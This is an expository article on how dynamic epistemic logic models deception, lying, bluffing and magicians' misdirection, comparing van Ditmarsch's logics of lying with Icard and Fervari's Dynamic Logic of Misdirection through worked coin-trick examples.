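# Deception and misdirection in dynamic epistemic logic, compared with belief-based definitions

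## The question and the logical tools

Dynamic epistemic logic studies how events change what people know and believe. It began in the late 1980s with public announcements, and logicians have since extended it to private messages, suspicions, lies and, recently, magic tricks. In one of these tricks, the French Drop, a magician seems to pass a coin from her left hand to her right but keeps it in the left, so the spectators end up wrong about where the coin is.

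Most people would readily call this deception, but several things happen at once, and it is harder to say which of them a definition must mention. The spectators believe that the coin is in the right hand. They also see, or seem to see, the coin change hands. The magician can see that it has stayed where it was, and she intends the whole effect.

On the standard philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, so what the person sees matters only insofar as it leads to a belief. In *Beyond the Spell*, Icard and Fervari (2024) define misdirection more broadly, as the intentional action of causing some misrepresentation in an agent. Misrepresentations include wrong observations and wrong beliefs, so their Dynamic Logic of Misdirection (DLM) has symbols for both what agents observe and what they believe. Whether the extra symbols are useful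 depends on what follows from the definitions, which rest on general logical tools older than DLM.

### Worlds and beliefs

A coin lies under a cup, either heads up or tails up. Two people sit at the table, and neither has looked at the coin. The performer, a, is about to do something aimed at the addressee, b. The letter h stands for "the coin lies heads up".

The model of this situation has two worlds, where a world is one complete way things could be. At world w the coin lies heads up, so h is true. At world v it lies tails up, so h is false. Suppose w is the actual world. The model also specifies which worlds are consistent with each agent's beliefs, called the agent's accessible worlds. Since neither person has looked, both w and v are accessible to both of them, from either world.

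The formula B_a φ, "a believes that φ", is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world accessible to a from there. At w, the performer does not believe h, because h is false at the accessible world v. She does not believe ¬h ("not h") either, because h is true at w. She does believe "heads or tails", which is true at both worlds.

The clause also applies to beliefs about beliefs. At both worlds, a does not believe h. Exactly those two worlds are accessible to b, so b believes that a does not believe h (B_b ¬B_a h). This belief is correct for the moment.

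Logicians usually put three conditions on belief, and each corresponds to a property of the accessibility relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives the same correspondences for knowledge and notes that they can also be read in terms of belief.

| Condition on the agent | Formula | Property of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are consistent | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | Serial: from every world, at least one world is accessible |
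| The agent is aware of what she believes | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | Transitive: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
| The agent is aware of what she does not believe | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | Euclidean: if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |

If a world v is accessible from w, then by transitivity every world accessible from v is also accessible from w, and by the Euclidean property every world accessible from w is also accessible from v. The agent therefore has the same accessible worlds at v as at w, so a single set of worlds represents her state of belief. Seriality ensures that this set is not empty.

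Nothing in the table requires the actual world to belong to that set. If it does belong, everything the agent believes is true, because whatever holds at all her accessible worlds also holds at the actual one. A logic of knowledge adds this requirement, called reflexivity, but a logic of deception has to omit it.

The resulting agent is idealised. She is aware of all her own beliefs, and since she believes whatever holds throughout her accessible worlds, she also believes every logical consequence of what she believes. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, concede that real people are nothing like this and compare the idealisation to studying motion on a frictionless plane. They also defend it on practical grounds, since in a game or a war it is safer to plan against an opponent who overlooks nothing. Deceivers have the same reason to plan for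 a clever audience. But the model leaves out real cons that exploit sloppy inference, because an addressee who never reasons badly can go wrong only through the information she receives or the false beliefs she already holds.

### Actions as models

The first dynamic epistemic logic, Jan Plaza's 1989 logic of public announcements, could not represent deception because it allows only true announcements. Each announcement removes from the model every world at which the announced sentence is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* traces the next step to Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld, who let agents accept information whether or not it is true. They also allowed private announcements, which reach one agent without the others suspecting that anyone has learned anything. After such an event, an agent may no longer consider the actual world possible.

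Most logicians in the field now use the framework from Baltag, Moss and Solecki's *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (1999), an earlier version of which they presented in 1998. They represent an action with the same kind of structure as a state of belief, because people can be unsure or wrong about what is happening in front of them, just as they can about which world they are in. An action is therefore a set of possible events, together with a record of which events each agent thinks may be happening.

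Baltag and colleagues meant their framework from the outset to cover lying, being lied to and communication over secret channels. They stated explicitly that it models only how actions affect information and leaves out the agents' intentions. This omission matters for comparing definitions, because intention is half of the standard definition of deception.

In full, an action model consists of:

- a finite set of events;
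- for each agent, a relation showing which events she thinks may be happening, given the event that really is happening;
- for each event, a precondition, which is a formula that must be true at a world for the event to happen there;
- for each event, postconditions, which fix the truth values that the event gives to basic propositions.

Throughout, e is the event marked as really happening, and f is the event that the addressee takes to be happening. An action model contains only the agents' views of the action. Their views of the coin belong to the model of worlds, so a modeller can apply the same action to many starting situations.

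The product update combines the two models in three steps. First, it pairs each world with each event whose precondition is true there, and these pairs become the worlds of the new model. Second, it makes the pair (v, f) accessible to an agent from the pair (w, e) if world v was accessible to her from world w and, when event e happens, she thinks event f may be happening. Third, it sets the basic propositions named in the event's postconditions to the values given there and leaves the others as they were in the original world.

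### A secret look

Suppose now that the performer lifts the cup and sees heads while the addressee notices nothing. The example comes from *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2008), where the players are called Anne and Bill.

The action model has two events, e and f. In e, the performer sees heads. Its precondition is h, because the performer can see heads only if the coin shows heads. In f, nothing happens. Its precondition is ⊤, a formula that is true everywhere, because f can occur in any world. Neither event changes any facts. When e occurs, the performer thinks that e is occurring, but the addressee thinks that f is. When f occurs, both think that f is occurring.

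Two worlds and two events make four possible pairs. The pair (v,e) is excluded because h is false at v, so e cannot happen there. The other three pairs are the worlds of the new model. The actual world is (w,e), where the coin lies heads up and the performer has looked.

The links follow from the matching rule. At (w,e), the performer thinks only e is happening, and (w,e) is the only surviving pair that contains e, so it is the only world accessible to her. The addressee at (w,e) thinks only f is happening. Both w and v were accessible to her, and f can happen at both, so (w,f) and (v,f) are now accessible to her.

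| World | Coin | Accessible to the performer a | Accessible to the addressee b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w,e), actual | heads | (w,e) | (w,f), (v,f) |
| (w,f) | heads | (w,f), (v,f) | (w,f), (v,f) |
| (v,f) | tails | (w,f), (v,f) | (w,f), (v,f) |

At the actual world the performer now believes h. The addressee still has no opinion about the coin, since h is true at one of her accessible worlds and false at the other. But at both of those worlds the performer does not believe h. So the addressee wrongly believes that the performer has not learned which side of the coin faces up.

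The addressee already held her mistaken belief before the look (B_b ¬B_a h was true), and it was correct then. The action changed the fact her belief was about but left her mind unchanged. The performer made the belief false but did not cause her to hold it, so even in this small case the standard definition doesn't clearly settle whether the performer caused a false belief.

The table also shows why a world has to be more than a list of facts about the coin. The coin lies heads up at both (w,e) and (w,f), and the two worlds differ only in what the performer believes.

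### Where false beliefs come from

By the matching rule, the actual pair (w,e) is accessible to the addressee if and only if w was accessible to her beforehand and she thinks that e may be happening. When both conditions hold, all her beliefs after the action are true. So if the actual world was accessible to her at the start, she can acquire a false belief only if she rules out the event that is actually happening. Baltag (2002), in *A Logic for Suspicious Players*, allows a deceived agent to consider the current action impossible, which excludes it from her alternatives.

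In an open look, by contrast, the performer lifts the cup in full view of the addressee, who cannot see the coin. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi model this with one event for seeing heads and another for seeing tails. The addressee cannot tell which event is happening, but she considers the real one possible. After the update she still does not know how the coin lies, but she correctly believes that the performer knows, and she has no false belief.

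Suspicion can also change who ends up with the false belief. In one of the scenarios of Baltag and colleagues, two children exchange information while a third, C, seems to be asleep. If C really is asleep, the structure is that of the secret look, and C ends with false beliefs about what the others know. In a variant, C only pretends to sleep and thinks she hears whispering. The action model then needs four events, because the exchange may or may not happen and C may or may not be suspicious. C now considers the real event possible, but the two who whispered rule it out because they falsely believe that C suspects nothing.

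### Actions that change facts

The secret look did not change any coin, but many tricks do change something physical, and postconditions describe those changes. Baltag and colleagues mentioned fact-changing actions in 1999 as a natural extension but left them out to keep the basic notions simple. Baltag later introduced an action that flips the truth value of a proposition. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi use a more general version, which they credit to Jan van Eijck's work of 2004 and which Icard and Fervari follow in their treatment of postconditions. An event in this version can assign new values to several propositions at once, and each new value can be that of any formula, evaluated before the event. DLM permits only the values true and false. This restriction does not reduce expressive power, because van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that an event with complicated postconditions can always be replaced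 by several events with simple ones.

A second example using the same definitions shows what postconditions add. Both people see the coin lying heads up, so w is the only world and is accessible to both. The performer then turns the coin over unnoticed. This event, e, has the precondition ⊤ and a postcondition that makes h false. In event f, nothing happens, as before, and the addressee takes f to be the real event. The new worlds are (w,e), where the coin shows tails, and (w,f), where it still shows heads. From (w,e), only (w,e) is accessible to the performer and only (w,f) to the addressee. The addressee therefore believes that the coin is heads up, although it is tails up. This time her mistake is about the coin itself, but again she has not changed her mind about anything.

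Postconditions make the framework very flexible, perhaps too flexible. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that, for any finite starting model and any consistent formula, some action model makes the formula true, provided that the agents the formula mentions start with consistent beliefs. They regard the result as both strong and weak, because when facts can be changed at will, the present situation places no constraint on what comes next. For a theory of deception, then, finding an action model that produces the right false belief proves very little. Anyone who proposes a model of a lie or a fake pass also has to show that its events, preconditions and links match what happens in one.

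### Statements about what an action brings about

The logic has two kinds of formula for describing the results of events, which are used to state definitions and prove things about them. The box formula [A,e]φ means that if event e of action model A can happen in the current situation, φ is true afterwards. The diamond formula ⟨A,e⟩φ means that e can happen and φ is true afterwards.

Box and diamond formulas for an action e have the same truth value wherever the precondition of e holds. Where it fails, every box formula is true and every diamond formula is false. For example, nobody can see heads at the tails world v, so every box formula for the secret look is true there, including "after the action the coin lies both heads up and tails up". A definition of successful deception that used only the box would count a trick as successful in any situation where the performer could not perform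 it. Icard and Fervari therefore recommend the diamond for anyone who wants to guarantee that the action takes place.

Evaluating either formula by the definition means constructing the product model, which soon becomes laborious. Reduction axioms offer a way round this. They are equivalences that turn a claim about what will be true after an action into a claim about what is true now. In the form that Icard and Fervari use, with pre(e) for the precondition of e and post(e)(p) for the value that e gives to p, there are four:

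```
[A,e] p         ↔   pre(e) → post(e)(p)
[A,e] ¬φ        ↔   pre(e) → ¬[A,e] φ
[A,e] (φ ∧ ψ)   ↔   [A,e] φ ∧ [A,e] ψ
[A,e] B_a φ     ↔   pre(e) → B_a [A,g] φ,
                    for every event g that a thinks
                    may be happening when e happens
```

The fourth is the most important. It means that an agent will believe φ after the action if she now believes, of each event she would take to be happening, that φ would be true after it. Her resulting beliefs depend on what she thinks is happening, and the real event matters only through its precondition.

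Each axiom moves the box further into the formula, past a negation or a belief operator, until it reaches a basic proposition and disappears. The false belief from the secret look makes a convenient test. The claim to rewrite is that, after the look, the addressee believes that the performer does not believe h:

```
    [A,e] B_b ¬B_a h
↔   h → B_b [A,f] ¬B_a h      (b takes f to be happening)
↔   h → B_b ¬[A,f] B_a h      (the precondition of f is always true)
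↔   h → B_b ¬B_a [A,f] h      (at f, a takes f to be happening)
↔   h → B_b ¬B_a h            (f leaves the coin alone)
```

The last line contains no action. If the coin lies heads up, the addressee will believe after the look that the performer is ignorant if and only if she believed it before. This confirms the table's result without using pairs or links, and it holds for every starting model.

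Rewriting of this kind always succeeds in DLM, because the language has no operator for common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on). Baltag and colleagues showed that it can fail in languages with such an operator. Logicians value the reduction mainly because it makes completeness proofs easy. Once every formula is equivalent to one without actions, a complete set of axioms for belief, together with the reduction axioms, is enough. DLM omits the consistency axiom for belief, because an update can leave an agent with no accessible world.

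The reduction also limits what action models can contribute to a theory of deception, because anything expressible with them is already expressible in the language without them. If that language can express only facts and beliefs, adding action models will not let it express seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who travels unnoticed to a secure place, reads a coded message that p is true, and destroys it. The action model for this has an event with precondition p, which only the agent takes to be happening, and an event with precondition ⊤, which everyone else takes to be happening. With h in place of p, this is exactly the model of the performer secretly looking under the cup, so the logic represents seeing a coin and reading a message identically. To distinguish showing from telling, Icard and Fervari therefore had to add their symbols for observation to the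 underlying language, where postconditions can change them like any other basic proposition.

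## Telling something false: lies as changes of belief

In the secret look and the unnoticed turning of the coin, the addressee already held the belief that ended up false. A lie can give her a new false belief. Before the lie, she has no opinion about which side of the coin is up, and afterwards she believes it is heads.

Logicians who model lying tend to start from Augustine, who wrote around AD 395 that a person lies by having one thing in mind and uttering another. On this view, lying depends on what the speaker believes, so a speaker can say something false honestly or lie while saying something true. *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2012) follows Augustine, defining lying that p as communicating p while believing ¬p, with the intent that others believe p. The paper's logic leaves out the intent and models how the lie changes listeners' beliefs.

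### A lie from outside the model

The simplest version also leaves out the speaker, treating her as an observer whose beliefs the listeners take for the truth. A lie that φ then requires only that φ be false.

In the coin example, h is true at world w (heads) and false at world v (tails). This time, v is the actual world. The addressee b has not looked at the coin, so both worlds are accessible to her from either one. A speaker who is not an agent in the model announces h.

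Plaza's rule for true announcements would delete v, the actual world, if it were applied to a lie. The model would then have no actual world at which to check what the addressee believes. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues meet the same problem when they try to model a lie as a single event whose precondition is the false sentence. The event cannot happen at the actual world, so the updated model has no actual world.

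*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011) describes a more general obstacle. If everyone's beliefs are correct at the start, every world is accessible from itself. Deleting worlds never breaks the link between a surviving world and itself, so the actual world, if it survives, stays accessible from itself and everyone's beliefs stay true. People can therefore learn from an update that only deletes worlds, but it cannot make them believe something false.

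The remedy, which goes back to Gerbrandy and Groeneveld, is to keep all the worlds and remove links. After an announcement of φ, a world is accessible to the addressee only if it was accessible before and φ is true there. In the example, both worlds remain, but the addressee loses her links to v. From the actual world v, only w is accessible to her, so she believes h, although h is false at v.

Had the coin been heads up, exactly the same removal of links would have modelled a true announcement. A lie and a truth differ here only in which world is actual, and this shows in the reduction axioms. With "true φ" for the outsider's true announcement and "lie φ" for her lie, they are:

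```
[true φ] B_b ψ   ↔   φ  → B_b [true φ] ψ
[lie φ]  B_b ψ   ↔   ¬φ → B_b [true φ] ψ
```

The operator on the right is "true φ" in both lines. After a lie, the addressee believes whatever she expected to hold after a true announcement of the same sentence. In action models, event e has the precondition ¬φ, event f has the precondition φ, and the addressee thinks that f is happening whichever event occurs.

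### When the liar is one of the agents

An outside speaker who is never wrong cannot make an honest mistake or accidentally tell the truth while trying to lie. To represent these cases, the model has to include the speaker and her beliefs.

Van Ditmarsch shows that "a lies that φ" cannot be treated as the outsider's false announcement that a believes φ, even though logicians commonly treat "a truthfully announces φ" as the outsider's true announcement that a believes φ. Suppose that the performer has seen that the coin is tails up, so only v is accessible to her from v. The outsider announces that the performer believes h. This is false at v, so everyone loses their links to v, including the performer, who had no others. With nothing accessible to her from v, she now believes every statement, including contradictions.

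He therefore gives agents their own announcements, with three preconditions that between them cover every case:

| Announcement that φ | Precondition | With the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | B_a φ | She thinks she saw heads and says "heads" |
| Lying | B_a ¬φ | She thinks she saw tails and says "heads" |
| Bluffing | ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) | She has not looked and says "heads" |

"Truthful" here means honest, so a performer who misread the coin makes a truthful announcement that is false. *Editors' Review and Introduction* (van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge, 2020) recounts the reverse case, from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tries to mislead his jailers about where a comrade is hiding and unwittingly gives away the real place. His statement counts as a lie in this logic because he believed it was false.

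To bluff, the outsider would have to announce a sentence that was neither true nor false, so the devil, as van Ditmarsch puts it, "can lie, but it cannot bluff." For an ordinary agent, whether an announcement is a bluff or a lie depends on its exact words. If she has no idea which side of the coin is up, "heads" is a bluff, but "I believe it's heads" is a lie, because she is aware that she has no such belief. Van Ditmarsch would rather count both as bluffs, and he proves that one can always rewrite an announcement so that it no longer begins with the speaker's report of her own belief.

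Van Ditmarsch rejects the stricter precondition for lying that the addressee considers φ possible. The speaker may not know whether this holds, and what she says seems to be a lie either way.

All three announcements change the model in the same way. The speaker keeps all her links, while the addressee keeps only those to worlds where the speaker believes φ. Suppose both players know that the performer has looked at the coin and the addressee has not. The coin is tails up, and the performer says "heads".

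| World | Coin | Accessible to the performer a | Accessible to the addressee b before the lie | Accessible to b after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | heads | w | w, v | w |
| v, actual | tails | v | w, v | w |

At v the performer still believes that the coin is tails up. The one-word lie has made the addressee believe, falsely, both that the coin is heads up and that the performer thinks so too. The performer correctly believes that the lie has worked.

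The axioms for the addressee's beliefs follow the same pattern as before, with the speaker's belief in place of the facts:

```
[true_a φ]  B_b ψ   ↔   B_a φ               → B_b [true_a φ] ψ
[lie_a φ]   B_b ψ   ↔   B_a ¬φ              → B_b [true_a φ] ψ
[bluff_a φ] B_b ψ   ↔   ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ)   → B_b [true_a φ] ψ
```

The addressee takes the speaker to be truthful, whether or not she is. The speaker's axiom for lying has "lie" on both sides because she is aware that she is lying.

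The second axiom also gives a test for when a lie about the coin succeeds:

```
    [lie_a h] B_b h
↔   B_a ¬h → B_b [true_a h] h
↔   B_a ¬h → B_b (B_a h → h)
```

So the lie makes the addressee believe that the coin is heads up exactly when the addressee already believed that it is heads up if the performer thinks it is. The update makes the addressee trust the performer's honesty, but the addressee must already trust her information. The addressee did in the two-world example, because the addressee believed that the performer had seen the coin.

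The same logic has an action model with three events, one for each precondition, in which the addressee always thinks that the truthful event is happening. This makes the logic easy to compare with later systems. It also exposes a weakness that van Ditmarsch acknowledges, which is that nothing in the model marks the speaker as the one who acts. An event that nobody brings about, and that a and b observe differently, could have the same structure as a lie from a to b.

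### Telling in DLM

The telling actions in DLM are action models with just the two events e and f, and they change nothing except beliefs.

| Action | Precondition of e | Precondition of f |
|---|---|---|
| tell+ | B_a φ | φ ∧ B_a φ |
| tell- | B_a ¬φ | φ ∧ B_a φ |

Their definition links every event to every event for the performer, as if she could not distinguish a lie from a truth. This is harmless for tell-, because a performer with consistent beliefs who believes ¬φ is aware that she does. The precondition of f therefore fails at every world accessible to her, and no pair of such a world with f is in the new model.

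Icard and Fervari credit van Ditmarsch as the inspiration for tell-, but their f differs from his truthful event. His has the precondition B_a φ, and they add φ itself. To see what this does, suppose the addressee thinks the performer may have misread the coin. Three worlds are accessible to her:

| World | Coin | What the performer believes | Accessible to b after van Ditmarsch's lie that h | Accessible to b after tell- of h |
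|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | heads | heads | yes | yes |
| u | tails | heads | yes | no |
| v, actual | tails | tails | no | no |

Under van Ditmarsch's update, the addressee keeps both worlds at which the performer believes h. She comes to believe that the performer believes h, but still has no opinion about the coin. Under tell-, she keeps only w, so she comes to believe h as well.

A tell- about a basic proposition cannot fail. The test that was informative for van Ditmarsch's lie is trivial here, because the addressee only has to believe that if h is true and the performer believes h, then h is true. Icard and Fervari's definition therefore guarantees that the addressee will end up believing a lie about the coin. This is in tension with their remark that a performer cannot guarantee that her action will change what others believe, although the remark is correct for action models in general.

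The added φ builds trust in the speaker's information into the action instead of leaving it to the starting model. This works well for magic shows, where audiences tend to take things at face value, but less well for modelling a doubtful listener. Suppose the addressee believes that the coin lies tails up and that the performer has misread it, so only u is accessible to her. If the performer then says "heads", the beliefs of van Ditmarsch's addressee do not change, since she expected that. DLM's addressee loses u, because h is false there, and is left with no accessible world.

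DLM also has no action for bluffing. Giving e the precondition that the performer believes neither φ nor ¬φ would supply one.

### Lies the addressee cannot believe

An agent b with no accessible worlds is in the empty belief state. B_b φ means that φ holds at every world accessible to b, so she counts as believing every sentence and its negation. In van Ditmarsch's agent logic, this happens when the addressee was already sure that the speaker did not believe φ. In DLM, it happens whenever she was already sure that either φ was false or the speaker did not believe it, so believing ¬φ is enough.

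The problem also arises with true announcements. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate it with an agent who wrongly believes p and then hears, truthfully, that p is false. This is serious for a theory of deception because it means that nobody can undo a lie by confessing. After the lie in the two-world example, only the heads world is accessible to the addressee. If the performer then honestly says that the coin is tails up, the addressee has no accessible worlds left.

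Once an agent has lost all her links, no later action can restore one, because product update makes a pair accessible only if its world was accessible before.

A formal definition of successful deception also has to exclude the empty belief state explicitly. If deceiving someone only required getting her to believe something false, a lie that contradicts everything she believes would count as a complete success, because it would leave her believing every falsehood.

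Icard and Fervari dropped the consistency axiom because of this state, which they call undesirable but standard in dynamic epistemic logic. Van Ditmarsch treats accepting the lie anyway as one of three possible responses, and works out the other two in some detail.

A sceptical addressee ignores an announcement that contradicts what she believes and accepts any other. Steiner compares her to someone who gets unwelcome news on the telephone, shouts that the line is bad, and hangs up. In the simplest case, with an outside speaker and one listener, modelling this takes three events. Two are the usual true and false announcements of φ, each with the extra precondition that the listener considers φ possible. The third has the precondition that she believes ¬φ, and leaves her beliefs unchanged. The idea comes from work by Steiner and by Kooi and Renne.

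The model needs seven events for just two listeners, because one may find the announcement believable while the other does not. When the speaker is also an agent, she may not know whether the listeners have accepted her lie. Van Ditmarsch illustrates the consequences with an old riddle.

Anne and Bill each receive a natural number, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says, falsely, "I know your number." At this stage only a player holding 0 could know the other's number. Bill, with 3, thinks that Anne has 2 or 4, so he can see that she is lying. Anne could not have foreseen this, because for all she knew Bill had 1, and in that case he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0.

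A credulous Bill ends up in the empty belief state. A sceptical Bill still thinks that Anne has 2 or 4, but his beliefs about her beliefs have changed. Van Ditmarsch observes informally that Bill now has reason to favour 2, because if Anne had 4, she would have expected him to have 3 or 5 and would have known that the lie could not work.

A lie that the listener rejects can also deceive her about what the speaker believes. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge describe Alice and Carol, who both know that Bob is not a spy, though neither knows that the other knows. Alice tells Carol that Bob is a spy. Carol does not believe it, but she comes to believe, falsely, that Alice does.

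Fowler, Thieme and Licato (2017), in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, think that only sceptical addressees are worth studying, since credulous ones by nature believe whatever anyone tells them. This is partly right, but such scepticism only protects beliefs the addressee already has. If she has no prior opinion, she believes the first lie she hears, then rejects the liar's later confession because it contradicts the lie.

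Chow (2020), in *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation*, considers two ways an agent could react when she notices that a message contradicts what she believes. She could ignore it or, more boldly, treat it as evidence of the opposite and accept its negation. Chow builds a logic for each policy and proves that the two are equivalent when every sentence is either true or false. The agent notices the conflict only because she already believes the negation, so accepting it adds nothing.

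**Revising beliefs.** The remaining option is to accept the lie and give up whatever contradicts it. To represent this, the model must also record how plausible each agent finds the worlds she cannot rule out. She believes whatever holds at the most plausible ones. Agents rank events by plausibility too. In van Ditmarsch's version, which builds on work by Baltag and Smets, the addressee considers it most plausible that the speaker is truthful, less plausible that the speaker is bluffing, and least plausible that the speaker is lying. The update ranks world-event pairs by the plausibility of their events, and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties.

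Suppose b has not ruled out either side of the coin but finds tails more plausible, so she believes, correctly, that it is tails. An outside speaker now says "heads". The tails world v can combine only with the lying event e, whose precondition is ¬h, and the heads world w only with the true announcement f. Because b finds f more plausible than e, (w,f) moves ahead of (v,e) and she now believes heads. Her beliefs are still consistent, and the tails world remains in the model, ranked second. If the speaker then says "tails", the order flips again.

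Van Ditmarsch takes his title from a Grimm fairy tale full of lies that nobody believes. He contrasts it with the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a man invents lying in a world where everyone believes everything. The man announces a fact, then its negation, then the fact again, and his listeners accept each announcement even when it contradicts what they believed before. The plausibility model seems to fit them better than the credulous one, because a credulous agent would be stuck with inconsistent beliefs after the second announcement.

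In the basic framework, an agent for whom the actual world was accessible could acquire a false belief only by ruling out the event that was really happening. In the plausibility model, the addressee considers it possible that the speaker is lying but forms a false belief by ranking that possibility too low, which is surely closer to how most people are deceived.

The reduction axioms now need a new operator for conditional belief (what an agent would believe if φ were true). The ranking is also crude, because the addressee always believes the latest speaker, however unreliable, about any factual claim the addressee has not ruled out, whereas the sceptic believed the first speaker. Van Ditmarsch concedes that his agents believe a lie completely or not at all, so their confidence cannot grow as evidence accumulates.

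### Deceiving by lying, by bluffing and by telling the truth

In the cases so far, the addressee comes to believe the sentence that the speaker announces. A speaker can also announce one sentence to make the addressee believe a different one, and the announced sentence may be true.

Sakama's *A Formal Account of Deception* (2015) extends van Ditmarsch's logic from lying to deception in general. According to Fowler and colleagues, Sakama holds that deception requires success, and his definition is closest to one that the philosopher James Mahon discusses. On this definition, x deceives y if and only if x causes y to believe something false that x does not believe to be true. The definition does not require x to lie, so it applies equally to each of the three kinds of announcement.

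Let φ be the sentence the performer announces and ψ the falsehood about the world that the addressee comes to believe. Translated into van Ditmarsch's operators, the definition gives three formulas, which are a reconstruction and not Sakama's own notation:

```
by lying:               ¬ψ ∧ ¬B_a ψ ∧ ¬B_b ψ ∧ ⟨lie_a φ⟩ (B_b ψ ∧ ¬B_b ⊥)
by bluffing:            ¬ψ ∧ ¬B_a ψ ∧ ¬B_b ψ ∧ ⟨bluff_a φ⟩ (B_b ψ ∧ ¬B_b ⊥)
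by telling the truth:   ¬ψ ∧ ¬B_a ψ ∧ ¬B_b ψ ∧ ⟨true_a φ⟩ (B_b ψ ∧ ¬B_b ⊥)
```

ψ is false before the announcement, and neither agent believes it. The diamond ensures that the announcement can take place, and afterwards the addressee believes ψ. The last clause excludes the empty belief state by requiring that she not believe a contradiction (⊥).

Applying the axioms shows that the conditions on the addressee's beliefs are the same whether the performer is lying, bluffing or telling the truth. She must consider it possible that the performer believes φ, and she must already believe that if the performer believes φ, then ψ is true. Only the condition on the performer's own beliefs differs between the three cases.

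The formulas differ in whether φ and ψ can be the same sentence. They can be for a liar or a bluffer, but not for a truthful speaker, who believes φ and does not believe ψ. She has to rely on the addressee to infer ψ from φ. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge describe the general pattern, in which the speaker believes and says p, believes that q is false, and believes that the addressee thinks p implies q. In an example from Fowler and colleagues, someone suspected of stealing a ham sandwich says only "I'm a vegetarian", and the accuser concludes that somebody else must have eaten it. If the suspect is a vegetarian who lapsed and ate the sandwich, the statement is true but the accuser's conclusion is false.

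These formulas do not fully capture "causes", since they require only that the addressee lacks the belief before the announcement and has it afterwards. They also apply to a speaker who never meant to mislead anyone, because none of the operators represents her intentions.

### Lies that become true

Announcements can be about beliefs as well as coins, and then announcing a sentence may change its truth value. In the classic case, a true sentence becomes false. If "Petra likes cheese and you don't know it" is true when someone says it, it stops being true as soon as the listener believes it.

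The same sentence can be a lie. Suppose Petra does not like cheese and the listener does not know whether she does. If he believes the speaker, he comes to believe, falsely, that Petra likes cheese. But he cannot keep believing the whole sentence, because he no longer thinks he is ignorant. He believes only that it was true when the speaker said it. Van Ditmarsch counts such a lie as successful if the listener believes the factual half.

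The second half of the number riddle contains a lie that goes the other way, from false to true. Anne begins by saying honestly, "I do not know your number." Bill replies falsely, "I know your number." Anne has 2, so she thinks that Bill has 1 or 3. If he had 1, her first remark would have told him that she did not have 0 and therefore had 2. She believes him, concludes that he has 1, and says, "I know your number." She is honestly mistaken. Bill thought she might have 4, but with 4 she could not have drawn any such conclusion, so he now learns that she has 2 and his lie has become true.

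Bill's lie became true only because of Anne's reply. In *True Lies* (2016), Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang study lies that become true just by being announced. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge give the typical example, which is saying "p or you believe that p" to someone who is uncertain about p when p is false.

In the coin example, the performer sees tails and says "Either it's heads, or you believe it's heads." This is a lie because both halves are false at the actual world v, and she knows it. The first half is true at w, so the addressee drops all links to v, keeps only those to w, and comes to believe h. The second half is now true at v, which makes the whole sentence true there. The performer can work this out, so she now believes what she said.

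The sentence became true, but this does not help the addressee. It is true only because she believes that the coin is heads up when it is tails up.

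## Observing without believing: how the logic represents sight

Beliefs are enough to model a lie, which the addressee hears. But magic tricks work mainly through sight, and people do not always form beliefs about what they see. Icard and Fervari therefore represent what an agent sees separately from what she believes, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, who distinguished two kinds of seeing.

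In simple seeing, also called non-epistemic seeing, a person sees a thing, whatever she believes about it. Suppose a parrot flies past the window of a woman who is lost in thought. Light from the parrot reaches her eyes and she sees it, but she does not recognise it as a parrot and may form no belief about it. In epistemic seeing, a person sees that something is so. If the woman had been paying attention, she would have seen that a parrot was flying past, and so would have believed it. A person can also believe something without seeing it, as when a witness tells her that a car has crashed in the next street.

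In *Merging Observation and Access in Dynamic Logic*, van Benthem (2008) had already drawn a similar distinction between "bare seeing" and "conscious realization". He treated these as two kinds of informational action, whereas Icard and Fervari distinguish between states an agent can be in.

### Observation atoms

DLM has two symbols for each agent and each basic proposition. In the coin example, o_b h means that the addressee b observes that the coin is heads up, and o_b ¬h means that she observes that it is not. Both are atoms, adapted from a logic of attention, so their truth values are part of the description of a world, just like the position of the coin. The logic imposes a single condition on them, the axiom Obs:

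```
o_b h → ¬o_b ¬h
```

At most one of the two atoms can be true, and both are false when a cup covers the coin, because b then observes neither heads nor tails. One symbol would not be enough, because ¬o_b h is true both when b sees tails and when b sees nothing.

Obs has the same shape as the consistency condition on belief. *Dynamics of Misdirection* (Icard and Fervari 2020), a workshop paper, presented the first version of the logic, in which visual perception was a modality, as belief is. A standard modal operator for sight would make an agent observe every logical consequence of what she observes. Representing observations as atoms avoids that idealisation, but it puts few constraints on what she observes. For example, a spectator could observe both l ("the coin is in the left hand") and r ("the coin is in the right hand"). The coin cannot be in both hands, but this does not violate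 Obs, which only forbids observing a proposition and its own negation. A modeller who wants the spectator to observe the coin in the right hand and nowhere else has to specify both o_b r and o_b ¬l.

Observation atoms cover only basic propositions and their negations. The addressee can believe that the performer observes heads (B_b o_a h), but no formula can express that she observes the performer observing heads.

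DLM has no rule that what an agent observes is true or that she believes it. Icard and Fervari leave out the rule about truth so that illusions and hallucinations can count as observations. With that rule, o_b h (b observes heads) would be false at any world where the coin is tails up, so no trick could lead b to observe heads there. A modeller would have to describe the victim of a fake pass as observing nothing false and only believing something false.

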